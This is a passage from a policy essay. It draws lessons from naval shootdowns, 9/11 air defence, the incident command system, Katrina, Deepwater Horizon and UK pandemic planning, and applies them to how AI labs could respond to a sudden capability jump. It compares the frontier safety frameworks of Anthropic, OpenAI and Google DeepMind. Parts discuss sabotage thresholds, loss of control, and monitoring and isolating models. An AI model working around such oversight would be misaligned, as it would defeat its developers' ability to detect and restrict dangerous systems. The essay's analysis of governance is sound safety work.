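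The revised rules allowed him to act before anyone shot at him. The Navy deleted most of the rules' text from the published report, so outsiders cannot check each of his steps against them, but his response fitted the attack he thought was coming. The warnings did not correct his mistake because a hostile pilot would have stayed silent, and so would an airliner's crew who had not heard them. Martins thought it plausible that he would not have fired under the old rules, but saw the false information he received as the direct cause.

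The crew's starting assumption also mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the mistaken F-14 report probably changed little, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

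This assumption seems poor for an area with so many airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week that July, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. But the captain was already in a gunfight, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. The AI companies that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 made a similar assumption, but their mistakes would have been much easier to undo. A lab can lift an unnecessary restriction, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a ship's captain can.

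Another frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. This fits the prediction that people with the same orders will disagree when a trigger depends on judgement. However, the two crews had slightly different evidence, because the *Sides* was not in the gunfight and its officers had not heard the false reports inside the *Vincennes*.

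Crowe's first account was also wrong. He said the aircraft was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The recordings showed that he was mistaken, but they did not establish why the captain fired. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the officer who passed it on. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have decided the matter, and the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. A lab's logs could likewise show what a model did and when staff knew, and people could still disagree about why the lab released it.

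Two incidents cannot establish that the Navy overcorrected after the *Stark*, and other ships had sailed for months under the revised rules without shooting down an airliner. Less serious errors did occur. On June 8, 1988, the *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. A record of such near misses would be more useful than an inquiry into one disaster for judging whether the rules were too strict or too loose.

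### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, analysed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and their pilots had to identify an aircraft by sight before shooting. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at high speed and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. The check would have been better if the wingman had said what he saw before hearing the lead pilot's identification. Similarly, a lab could have a second tester interpret an important result before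 hearing the first tester's conclusion.

Other safeguards had already failed. The helicopters were using the wrong identification code for that area because nobody had told the Army about the correct one. A radar plane was supposed to coordinate all aircraft, but its crew did not warn the fighters. The fighter pilots also expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them. Under the written procedure, fighters were supposed to enter the zone first each day, but Army helicopters had long been going in before them.

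Snook called this practical drift. Each group gradually adapts the procedures to its own work, usually for sensible reasons, while assuming everyone else still follows the original ones. The differences cause harm only on the rare occasions when the groups depend on each other. An AI company could drift this way if researchers began exempting small internal deployments from a safety check while the safety team still believed the check covered every model in use.

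### An order that did not reach the pilots, 2001

On September 11, 2001, US air defenders had a protocol for hijackings. The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) found that the protocol was based on the assumptions that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to find, that there would be time to consult senior officials, and that the hijackers would want to land somewhere. None of these assumptions was true that morning. The air defence centre responsible for the region had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no advance notice of the other three.

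Only senior leaders could authorise pilots to shoot down an airliner. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Vice President Dick Cheney gave that authorisation between 10:10 and 10:15 a.m., after speaking to the president. The last hijacked plane had crashed at 10:03. The order reached the regional air defence centre at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to the fighters over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots' only instructions were to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. At 10:39, Cheney told the defence secretary that he believed fighters had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but they had not shot down any.

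The delay in passing on the order caused no deaths and might have prevented some. At about 10:30, officials with Cheney heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and he again authorised fighters to engage the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

Meanwhile, the Secret Service had asked for other fighters from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, outside the normal chain of command. Pilots who took off from there starting at 10:42 could decide for themselves whether to shoot. Two groups of US fighters were protecting the same city under different rules, and neither the president nor the vice president knew about the second group. An AI company could have the same problem if one executive ordered a model withdrawn while another let a team keep using it to investigate the danger. The engineers who control access would need to know in advance whose order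 to follow.

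## The incident command system: field studies and disaster inquiries

Fire services built the incident command system to stop responders from working under conflicting orders. It sets fixed roles and regular replanning but leaves decisions to the people on the scene. Its record should therefore show whether instructions about roles and reviews work better in unfamiliar emergencies than instructions about actions.

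### Origins in the California fires of 1970

Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, 17 major fires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) explains that the fire services cooperated willingly but inefficiently. Nobody had an up-to-date picture of the whole region, so nobody could judge which fire most needed the few available crews. The agencies also used different radio frequencies, different terms and different organisation charts.

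Congress funded research, and seven federal, state and local agencies helped design a common system. Each agency guarded its independence and kept full command within its own territory. Chase admits that the agencies never agreed on many of the details, but by 1980 all of them had adopted the same terms, structure and procedures for managing a fire.

In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security extended the system to every kind of emergency. *NIMS in Action* (2008), a case study of the national version, notes that agencies must use it to qualify for federal preparedness funding.

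### Who does what

The senior officer in the first crew to arrive becomes the incident commander and at first holds every job. As the incident grows, the commander delegates jobs to others. The response to a large incident has four sections, each led by a chief who reports to the commander.

| Section | Job at a disaster | Possible job at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Carry out the plan, for example by fighting the fire | Restrict the model and monitor its use |
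| Planning | Track and forecast the situation, and write the next plan | Collect test results and forecast what the model may be able to do |
| Logistics | Supply equipment, transport and communications | Supply computing power and access permissions |
| Finance and administration | Track costs and contracts | Track costs and obligations to customers |

Three other officers advise the commander on public information, relations with other organisations and responders' safety. Unlike most testers at AI companies, the safety officer can stop a dangerous activity without asking the commander first.

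Each supervisor should manage three to seven people, ideally about five. If more arrive, the supervisor adds another layer of management. This limit on the span of control keeps a commander from having to listen to thirty people at once.

Command can pass to someone more senior or better qualified, but only after a briefing and an announcement to everyone involved. Seniority alone doesn't decide who commands. When the chief of Arlington County's fire department reached the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, his assistant chief, James Schwartz, had already taken command. According to *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007), the chief left Schwartz in charge because Schwartz had managed incidents more recently.

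If several agencies have legal responsibility for an incident, they can form a unified command, in which their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Schwartz kept sole command for the first hours because events were moving too fast for joint decisions. At 6 p.m. he called the main organisations together and explained how they would now share command.

### A plan that expires

Commanders divide a long incident into operational periods, usually of 12 or 24 hours, and go through the same steps in each:

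1. The commander sets objectives for the next period, such as keeping the fire west of a certain road until morning.
2. The operations chief proposes tactics and works out which crews and equipment they require.
3. The section chiefs check together that the plan is feasible, and the planning section writes it down.
4. The commander approves the plan, and supervisors brief their crews.
5. While the crews carry it out, the planning section collects information for the next plan.

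Everyone expects a new plan by morning, so nobody has to admit a mistake to change course. That should make it easier to drop a failing approach, although a tired commander can also reapprove yesterday's plan with only the date changed.

The procedure does not determine whether to save the houses or the power station, so a commander could follow every step and still choose the wrong objective.

### How fire crews combine structure with improvisation

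Organisation theorists have generally thought that bureaucracies work well only in stable conditions. The incident command system is very bureaucratic, yet fire crews use it in very unstable conditions. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied one fire department to find out how the system works in such conditions, and published their findings in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2001.

The department's officers could change the structure quickly. They built it up piece by piece, moved people between roles and let authority pass informally to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. When an approach failed, they pulled everyone back and started again. Crews could also improvise with tools and procedures, provided that they served the commander's goals and did not endanger anyone else. Officers worked constantly to maintain a shared picture of the incident, which the crew at Mann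 Gulch had lacked, so that a crew could try something new safely, knowing whose work it might disrupt.

Bigley and Roberts's study explains how a system that looks rigid can be flexible when experienced people use it. It covers a single department and has no comparison group, so it can't show how often other users achieve the same flexibility.

### Where the system works and where it struggles

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), examined nine disasters that federal search and rescue teams had attended. The system worked best when its users already belonged to a community, when the work was routine for them and when few new groups or ways of working emerged during the response. They predicted that the government's attempt to use the system for all of disaster management would probably not succeed as intended. An AI company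 might meet the first condition, since its staff know one another, but responding to a sudden capability jump would by definition not be routine.

An incident can move too fast for the incident command system even when firefighters are using it. After the Cedar fire of 2003, San Diego's fire department reported that plans had become obsolete before commanders could set up the structure to carry them out. In that autumn's fires across southern California, plans rarely remained valid for more than six hours, and many firefighters acted without orders. Moynihan explains that they distinguished independent action, which serves the leader's known intentions when no command is functioning, from freelancing, which ignores a functioning command. Commanders accepted that independent action was sometimes unavoidable, but they worried that crews who had acted alone would be reluctant to rejoin a command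 that had failed them.

The system also does not specify which agency will lead. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, federal officials had a legal case for taking control because the target was a federal building, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) initially wanted to. The FBI's senior agent on the scene had seen his agency's relations with local police break down during the siege at Waco and was determined to avoid a repeat. He agreed that the fire chief should lead, and in return the chief promised that his crews would protect evidence. Local responders had taken part in a joint disaster exercise the year before.

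Moynihan argues in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2008; journal version 2009) that such relationships fundamentally affect how well the formal hierarchy works. People from other organisations follow the commander named on a chart partly because they trust that person. But the Oklahoma City and Pentagon responses had other advantages too. Each site was small and easy to reach, and most of the victims had died immediately, so a delay would have caused fewer deaths than it would in a flood.

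Little is known about whether the system improves outcomes. Chase reports an estimate that the whole Californian design could cut firefighting costs and fire losses by more than 15%, but researchers calculated this before the design was in use. Cole's *The Incident Command System* (2000) gathered the opinions of experienced California commanders after 25 years of use. They valued the clear hierarchy, common terms and regularly updated plans, but thought the system was weaker at bringing in people from outside the fire service. Jessica Jensen and Steven Thompson's 2016 literature review in *Disasters* found a small body of research with very little evidence on results. A later study, *The structure of effective governance of disaster response networks*, asked 25 top-level incident commanders what an effective response looks like, because data linking particular structures to success were still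 missing.

Better evidence would be hard to collect because departments that use the system well tend to be good at other things too. Arlington's department was among the top three in its state, so we can't tell how much the system contributed to its success at the Pentagon. Disaster inquiries have the same weakness and, like the naval inquiries, over-represent failures. But they can show what happens when an emergency exceeds what responders planned for.

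### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

In most American disasters, local officials ask the state for help, and the state asks the federal government. Planners call this a pull system. Because a catastrophe could leave local officials unable to ask, the National Response Plan of 2004 had a Catastrophic Incident Annex that switched the government to a push system, in which federal agencies send help without waiting for requests. The annex assumed that responders might have no reliable picture of events for 24 to 48 hours and would have to start without one.

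Its trigger was a judgement by one person, the secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff. He also had to declare an incident of national significance, convene a group of senior officials to look several days ahead, and appoint someone to coordinate the federal response. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) found that he did these things late or not at all:

- On Saturday, August 27, forecasters predicted that a hurricane of category 4 or 5 would hit New Orleans, whose levees could withstand roughly a category 3. The committee concluded that Chertoff should have acted that day.
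- On Monday morning, the hurricane made landfall and the levees began to fail. By about 7 p.m., a FEMA official had seen a breach from a helicopter and telephoned the agency's director.
- On Tuesday, after 6 a.m., the White House accepted that the breach was real. Chertoff convened the senior group about 36 hours after landfall and appointed FEMA's director, Michael Brown, who had not taken the required training, as coordinator.
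- On Thursday, buses and boats arrived in large numbers to evacuate people from the flooded city.

Chertoff never invoked the annex. His department later explained that the annex was for events with little or no warning, and the hurricane had been visible for days. But a supplement to the annex named hurricanes. Moynihan attributes the mistake to the department's origins. Its leaders had written the new policies in response to the September 11 attacks and expected to use them in full only after another terrorist attack. The Select Committee wrote that officials at every level seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans". The trainee anaesthetists who rarely opened a checklist until they were sure of the diagnosis made a similar error.

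Officials in the field eventually created their own push system. *A Failure of Initiative* reproduces emails between Bill Carwile, who ran FEMA's operation in Mississippi, and Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director. Fugate began buying water and ice for Mississippi without being sure anyone had formally requested them, and Carwile promised to sort out the paperwork later. The two men had worked together during the previous year's hurricanes. In Louisiana, FEMA staff flew food to stranded people and hired more than 100 ambulances without a request from the state. Other FEMA staff did not act on state officials' telephone requests because they assumed written ones would follow. Without an order to switch systems, each official had to guess which rules still applied.

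A 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam planned for almost the same storm as Katrina. The resulting draft plans were incomplete, but the Senate inquiry's *Overview* reports that officials used ideas from them with some success. It also credits the Coast Guard's extensive planning and training for the rescue of more than 33,000 people.

The incident command system barely functioned. At least three federal commands operated in the field, and Louisiana brought in consultants after landfall to teach its officials how the system worked. Better command could not have prevented a disaster, since the storm affected 92,000 square miles and destroyed much of the communications network. The Select Committee found that even the neglected annex, if followed as written, would have delayed the active-duty military.

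### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Oil flowed from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The federal regulator had approved BP's response plan for the Gulf, but the plan was what Clarke would call a fantasy document. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill noted that the plan listed walruses among the species at risk, though none live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier.

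The plan's more serious fault was assuming that responders could deal with a huge spill mainly by collecting oil at the surface. According to the plan, BP's contractors could recover more than 490,000 barrels a day, about eight times the well's daily flow. Skimming boats ended up recovering about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that escaped, less than a third of the plan's figure for a single day. BP had no tested way to quickly stop a leak 5,000 feet down, and drilling a relief well would take months.

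Engineers therefore had to invent methods during the spill. They lowered a steel dome over the leak, and icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. They pumped heavy mud into the well, and the oil pushed it back out. They injected dispersant at the seabed on a scale nobody had tried before. In July they finally fitted a new cap and closed its valves.

Closing the cap was dangerous because a damaged well could leak through the surrounding rock, where nobody could seal it. Government scientists and BP agreed beforehand how to interpret the pressure. A reading below 6,000 pounds per square inch would suggest a leak, and they would reopen the well within hours. A reading above 7,500 would suggest the well was sound. In between, the result would be ambiguous and the test could continue only for a limited time. The actual reading fell in this middle range. Some officials wanted to reopen the well,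 but overnight a government hydrologist built a model showing that a partly emptied reservoir could explain the low pressure. The cap stayed closed, and the official in charge extended the test a day at a time.

This is one of the best examples of deciding in advance during an emergency that no plan had foreseen. The team wrote its if-then rule within days, for a device that had not existed when the well exploded, and included an instruction for an unclear result. Many capability thresholds have no such instruction, so an ambiguous test leaves executives to argue over whether the model has crossed the threshold.

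BP belonged to the unified command, but the Coast Guard could give it orders. In the first weeks, however, the government's heavy reliance on BP for equipment, expertise and information weakened that authority. Early official estimates put the flow at 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day, when it was closer to 60,000. BP also had a financial interest in a low estimate, since its fines would depend on how much oil had escaped. State and local politicians further complicated the response because they were used to leading the response to hurricanes and resented a system that put federal officials and an oil company in charge.

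### The UK's pandemic plan, 2020

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry examined the country's preparations up to January 2020 and concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It focused on treating the sick and coping with deaths, on the assumption that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading. The 2017 national risk register included other new infectious diseases, but with a possible death toll of only up to about 100 people per outbreak.

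COVID-19 was not flu, and the UK had no antiviral stockpile that worked against it. By the end of 2023 the disease had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in the country. Ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy once the pandemic began and improvised a national lockdown, mass testing and contact tracing, and a scheme to pay the wages of people who could not work. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that nobody had planned to introduce a lockdown and that the policy was contrived in real time.

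A 2016 exercise had dealt with MERS, another coronavirus, and had raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but officials didn't act on them sufficiently. Failure to predict the virus was therefore at most part of the problem. The strategy treated spread as inevitable, so few people asked what it would take to prevent it. The inquiry criticised this groupthink and recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge official plans.

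The UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that assigning roles is not enough. So many bodies shared responsibility for preparedness that the inquiry called the arrangements labyrinthine. Some of the work on flu still proved useful, because the emergency legislation officials had drafted for a flu pandemic became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The inquiry is not a direct test of the incident command system, since Britain organises its emergency response differently from the United States.

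In all three disasters, the planned actions didn't suit the situation well, but legal powers, trained crews and working relationships were useful for purposes their creators had not foreseen. This only partly supports the prediction about roles and reviews. In the response to Katrina, the roles failed too, because few people had practised them and the person with the key role didn't recognise the emergency.

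### What an AI company could borrow

The planning cycle suits a capability jump better than a fast fire. A company with ten days to respond could write a plan each day, stating what staff believe about the model, what they will do by the next day and what result would change their minds. It could name its incident commander and two deputies in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate who leads. Carwile and Fugate's experience suggests that it should also introduce those people to the security, legal and product teams before they need to work together.

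Companies could practise using the incident command system on smaller problems. Schwartz thought his department managed the Pentagon attack well because it used the system every day, at every incident it attended. Technology companies could use outages in the same way. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's method for handling them, which is based on the incident command system.

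Chertoff's delay shows the risk of relying on one executive to declare the emergency. If unexplained test results are among the triggers, they should start the protocol automatically, and the executive should have to give written reasons to cancel it.

Daily review is riskier for an AI lab than for a fire crew. Firefighters gain nothing by pretending that a fire is out, but a company with a finished model has a reason to relax its restrictions, and each review is another chance for an executive to give in. The pressure test at Macondo suggests a safer default, in which a restriction remains until the evidence meets a condition that the team wrote down before seeing it.

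Other parts of the system depend on things an AI company lacks. Fire departments share a goal and send one another crews, as Florida sent supplies to Mississippi. A rival lab may have the expertise to help but would benefit commercially from a delay, and the company in trouble may not want to reveal what its model can do. Its staff may also disagree about whether there is an emergency, and the system has no method for settling that.

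An AI company's incident commander would answer to the chief executive, whereas BP had to answer to the Coast Guard. Wildfire agencies face a milder version of this problem, and they give an incoming commander a written delegation of authority that sets out the objectives and limits. A chief executive could sign a similar document that lets the commander keep a model restricted until the end of each operational period, even if the sales team wants it released. But the chief executive could withdraw the document at any time, unless the board or someone outside the company had the power to object.

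## What the current frameworks tell a decision-maker to do

Even with an incident commander in charge, someone has to decide whether a strange test result means restricting the model. Companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks to guide that decision. Suppose an executive gets such a result on a Monday, with a launch planned for Friday. The frameworks of the three leading companies are fairly clear about who makes the final decision but much less clear about what must stop, and none sets a deadline for stopping it.

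Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the company was still using the framework's thresholds to classify a new model on September 1 (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

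| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fires the trigger | The company finds that it has reached one of four thresholds | The company finds High or Critical ability in one of three fields | A test score reaches an alert threshold, set below the dangerous level |
| How often tests run | No fixed interval; a Risk Report every three to six months | Before major releases, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | No fixed interval; more often if progress speeds up |
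| Whether uncertainty counts | Partly, for two of the four thresholds | No general rule | Partly, because the alert comes early |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve in one special case | Board | No outside body |
| What must stop | Development and deployment, in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Release at High; further development at Critical | External launch, until a council accepts the safety case |
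| Time limit for stopping | None | None | None |
| Internal use | Covered by reporting duties | Covered for significant agents, and for all development at Critical | Large-scale use of models that could automate AI research |
| Main exception | Recommendations for the whole industry do not bind the company | The company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without them | Some measures depend on other developers adopting them |

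OpenAI staff also have a second document to consult, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the older framework covers only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation when it announced the new one.

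### Which dangers have a trigger

A sudden gain in hacking ability would have different consequences at each company. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic does not. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's executives could still hold the model back, since Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but a tester who wanted a pause could not point to a rule that required one.

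Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a threefold gain from more computing power and another threefold gain from better algorithms, or ninefold in total. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

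Besides a plausible link to automation, the policy requires the current pace of progress to be double both the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The July version clarified that the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace but other factors halved it, because overall progress would look normal.

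OpenAI set its top threshold for self-improvement, Critical, much higher than Anthropic's. A model reaches it by amounting to a superhuman research scientist, or by letting OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled might have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. For self-improvement, reaching High mainly requires stronger security.

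Neither measure of pace would be much use in the first days of a jump, because a trend takes months to establish. Anthropic partly solves this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It used that provision in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an investor filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, and said that it was still "evaluating the implications". A protocol should have settled most of those implications before the threshold was met.

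### When the evidence is unclear

Google DeepMind deals with uncertainty most directly. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. A score above the alert threshold requires a response plan, even if the model has not reached the dangerous level. The gap between the two is a safety buffer meant to last until the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the alert threshold. However, a buffer designed for steady progress may be too narrow for a sudden jump, which could carry a model past both the alert threshold and the dangerous level between rounds of tests.

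The standard of proof in Anthropic's policy varies by danger. For sabotage, it is enough that the AI systems could plausibly do serious harm if directed to. For automated research, the link between automation and the doubling need only be plausible, but the company must observe or expect the doubling itself, and the policy does not state how confident it has to be. The weapons thresholds describe what a model can do, also without stating a standard of proof.

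Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that staff should investigate further. In practice, OpenAI has treated doubt as a reason to act. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The framework would also have allowed an executive with different priorities to wait for more tests.

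Anthropic once reduced its reliance on the trigger by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it liked. Because of its promise, it wrote the report anyway. A company gives up little by writing extra reports, but it would give up much more by restricting every model that might have crossed a threshold.

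### What has to stop

The first version of Anthropic's policy gave the simplest instruction, which was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead.

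The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, the recommendations are very demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic's own plans are less strict:

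- exploring unconventional ways to protect its systems from the most capable attackers
- logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- testing Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings
- becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
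- publishing Risk Reports on the results, with outside review.

These measures could reduce the risk considerably, and some would help in any crisis. But most take months, and none requires anyone to switch off or restrict a model in the meantime.

Under the policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

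In what is probably the most likely case, a rival is a few months behind and nobody outside it knows how good its safeguards are. This fits neither scenario. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Its duty to delay begins only when the evidence about competitors is strong, so it has no such duty when it is unsure. The worked example on test accuracy supported the opposite default, in which a lab delays unless it has good evidence that release is safe.

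A sudden jump could make the first scenario more likely by giving Anthropic a large lead. Its executives would then need clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models within days, which they could hardly get without the rivals' cooperation.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026. The policy allows such a pause, but outside the two scenarios it has no rule for starting or ending one, so both decisions depend on the judgement of the people in charge.

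OpenAI's framework gives a firmer instruction. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A decision-maker can immediately act on the instruction to halt, but the condition for resuming is weaker because the framework doesn't define that standard, and the company that wants to resume also writes the conditions for doing so. At High, only the release has to wait, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

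OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful because the company must explain itself before it acts, though its own executives judge whether it has met them.

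Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability may not launch until an internal council accepts the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the right default if the lab learns that the model has reached that level a few days before a planned launch. The framework is less definite about halting development.

### Who makes the decision

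At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision about the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, only after approving the report.

This is clearer than the arrangements for Hurricane Katrina, because everyone can see who has to sign. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer and names no deputy for either, and both gaps would matter in an emergency. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about breaches, and these jobs conflict. Nor does the policy clearly give the officer the power to refuse the chief executive's order, which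 the earlier discussion of Ulysses suggested an enforcer should have.

The strongest outside check applies when executives argue that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here because the argument is tempting and would justify almost anything once the whole industry was taking large risks. The policy does not say who judges whether the argument played a major role, though the Responsible Scaling Officer handles questions of interpretation.

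OpenAI's chain of command is longer. Staff report what a model can do, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the group to process a report urgently, and its chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with the company's leaders. This provision is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to an instruction for a sudden jump, but it only speeds up the discussion and doesn't restrict the model in the meantime.

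Google DeepMind divides the work among several internal councils. People from different departments may notice different problems, but a tester with an urgent result needs to know which council to contact and can't learn that from a list of bodies that may be appropriate. American air defenders had a similar problem on September 11, when fighters over Washington took orders from two chains of command.

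An Anthropic employee who believes the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously, and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. The company must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and tell the board if it confirms a violation with serious safety consequences. These are good protections for someone who sees a colleague ignoring a rule, but a tester who finds an unexpected ability has a different problem, because there may not yet be a violation to report.

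### Deadlines and internal use

Anthropic's policy sets exact numbers for reporting, but none of them limits how long a dangerous model may stay in use. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the company's models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted text. If a report goes to outside reviewers, they must get it within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Quarterly updates to the board cover complaints about noncompliance, and a third party reviews the company's procedures about once a year.

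Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on March 1, and on March 10 its engineers find that a new internal model can do far more than anyone expected. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve important decisions about the model, but the policy sets no deadline for deciding whether the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. If the company decides on March 24 that they do, it has until April 23 to publish an analysis. The next full report might not appear until September 1, and outside reviewers might not comment until October. The company's engineers could use the model throughout, unless an executive stopped them.

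Outside reviewers could learn about such a model sooner as embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They might be able to warn people in March rather than explain in October what went wrong, but the July version of the policy gives them no role in the decision.

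Reporting duties still do some good before a crisis, because executives may take more care over decisions they know they will have to defend in public. If Anthropic decides between reports to use a risky model internally, it must also discuss that decision in its next Risk Report, including whether the decision still looks reasonable. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how it reviews models before using them internally. Such a review could catch a capability jump much earlier than a quarterly report would.

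OpenAI's framework applies to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further precautions for each stage of a model's life. Researchers keep new models in isolated computing environments, and the company tests the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) and monitors them closely once staff start using them. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

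### Meta and xAI

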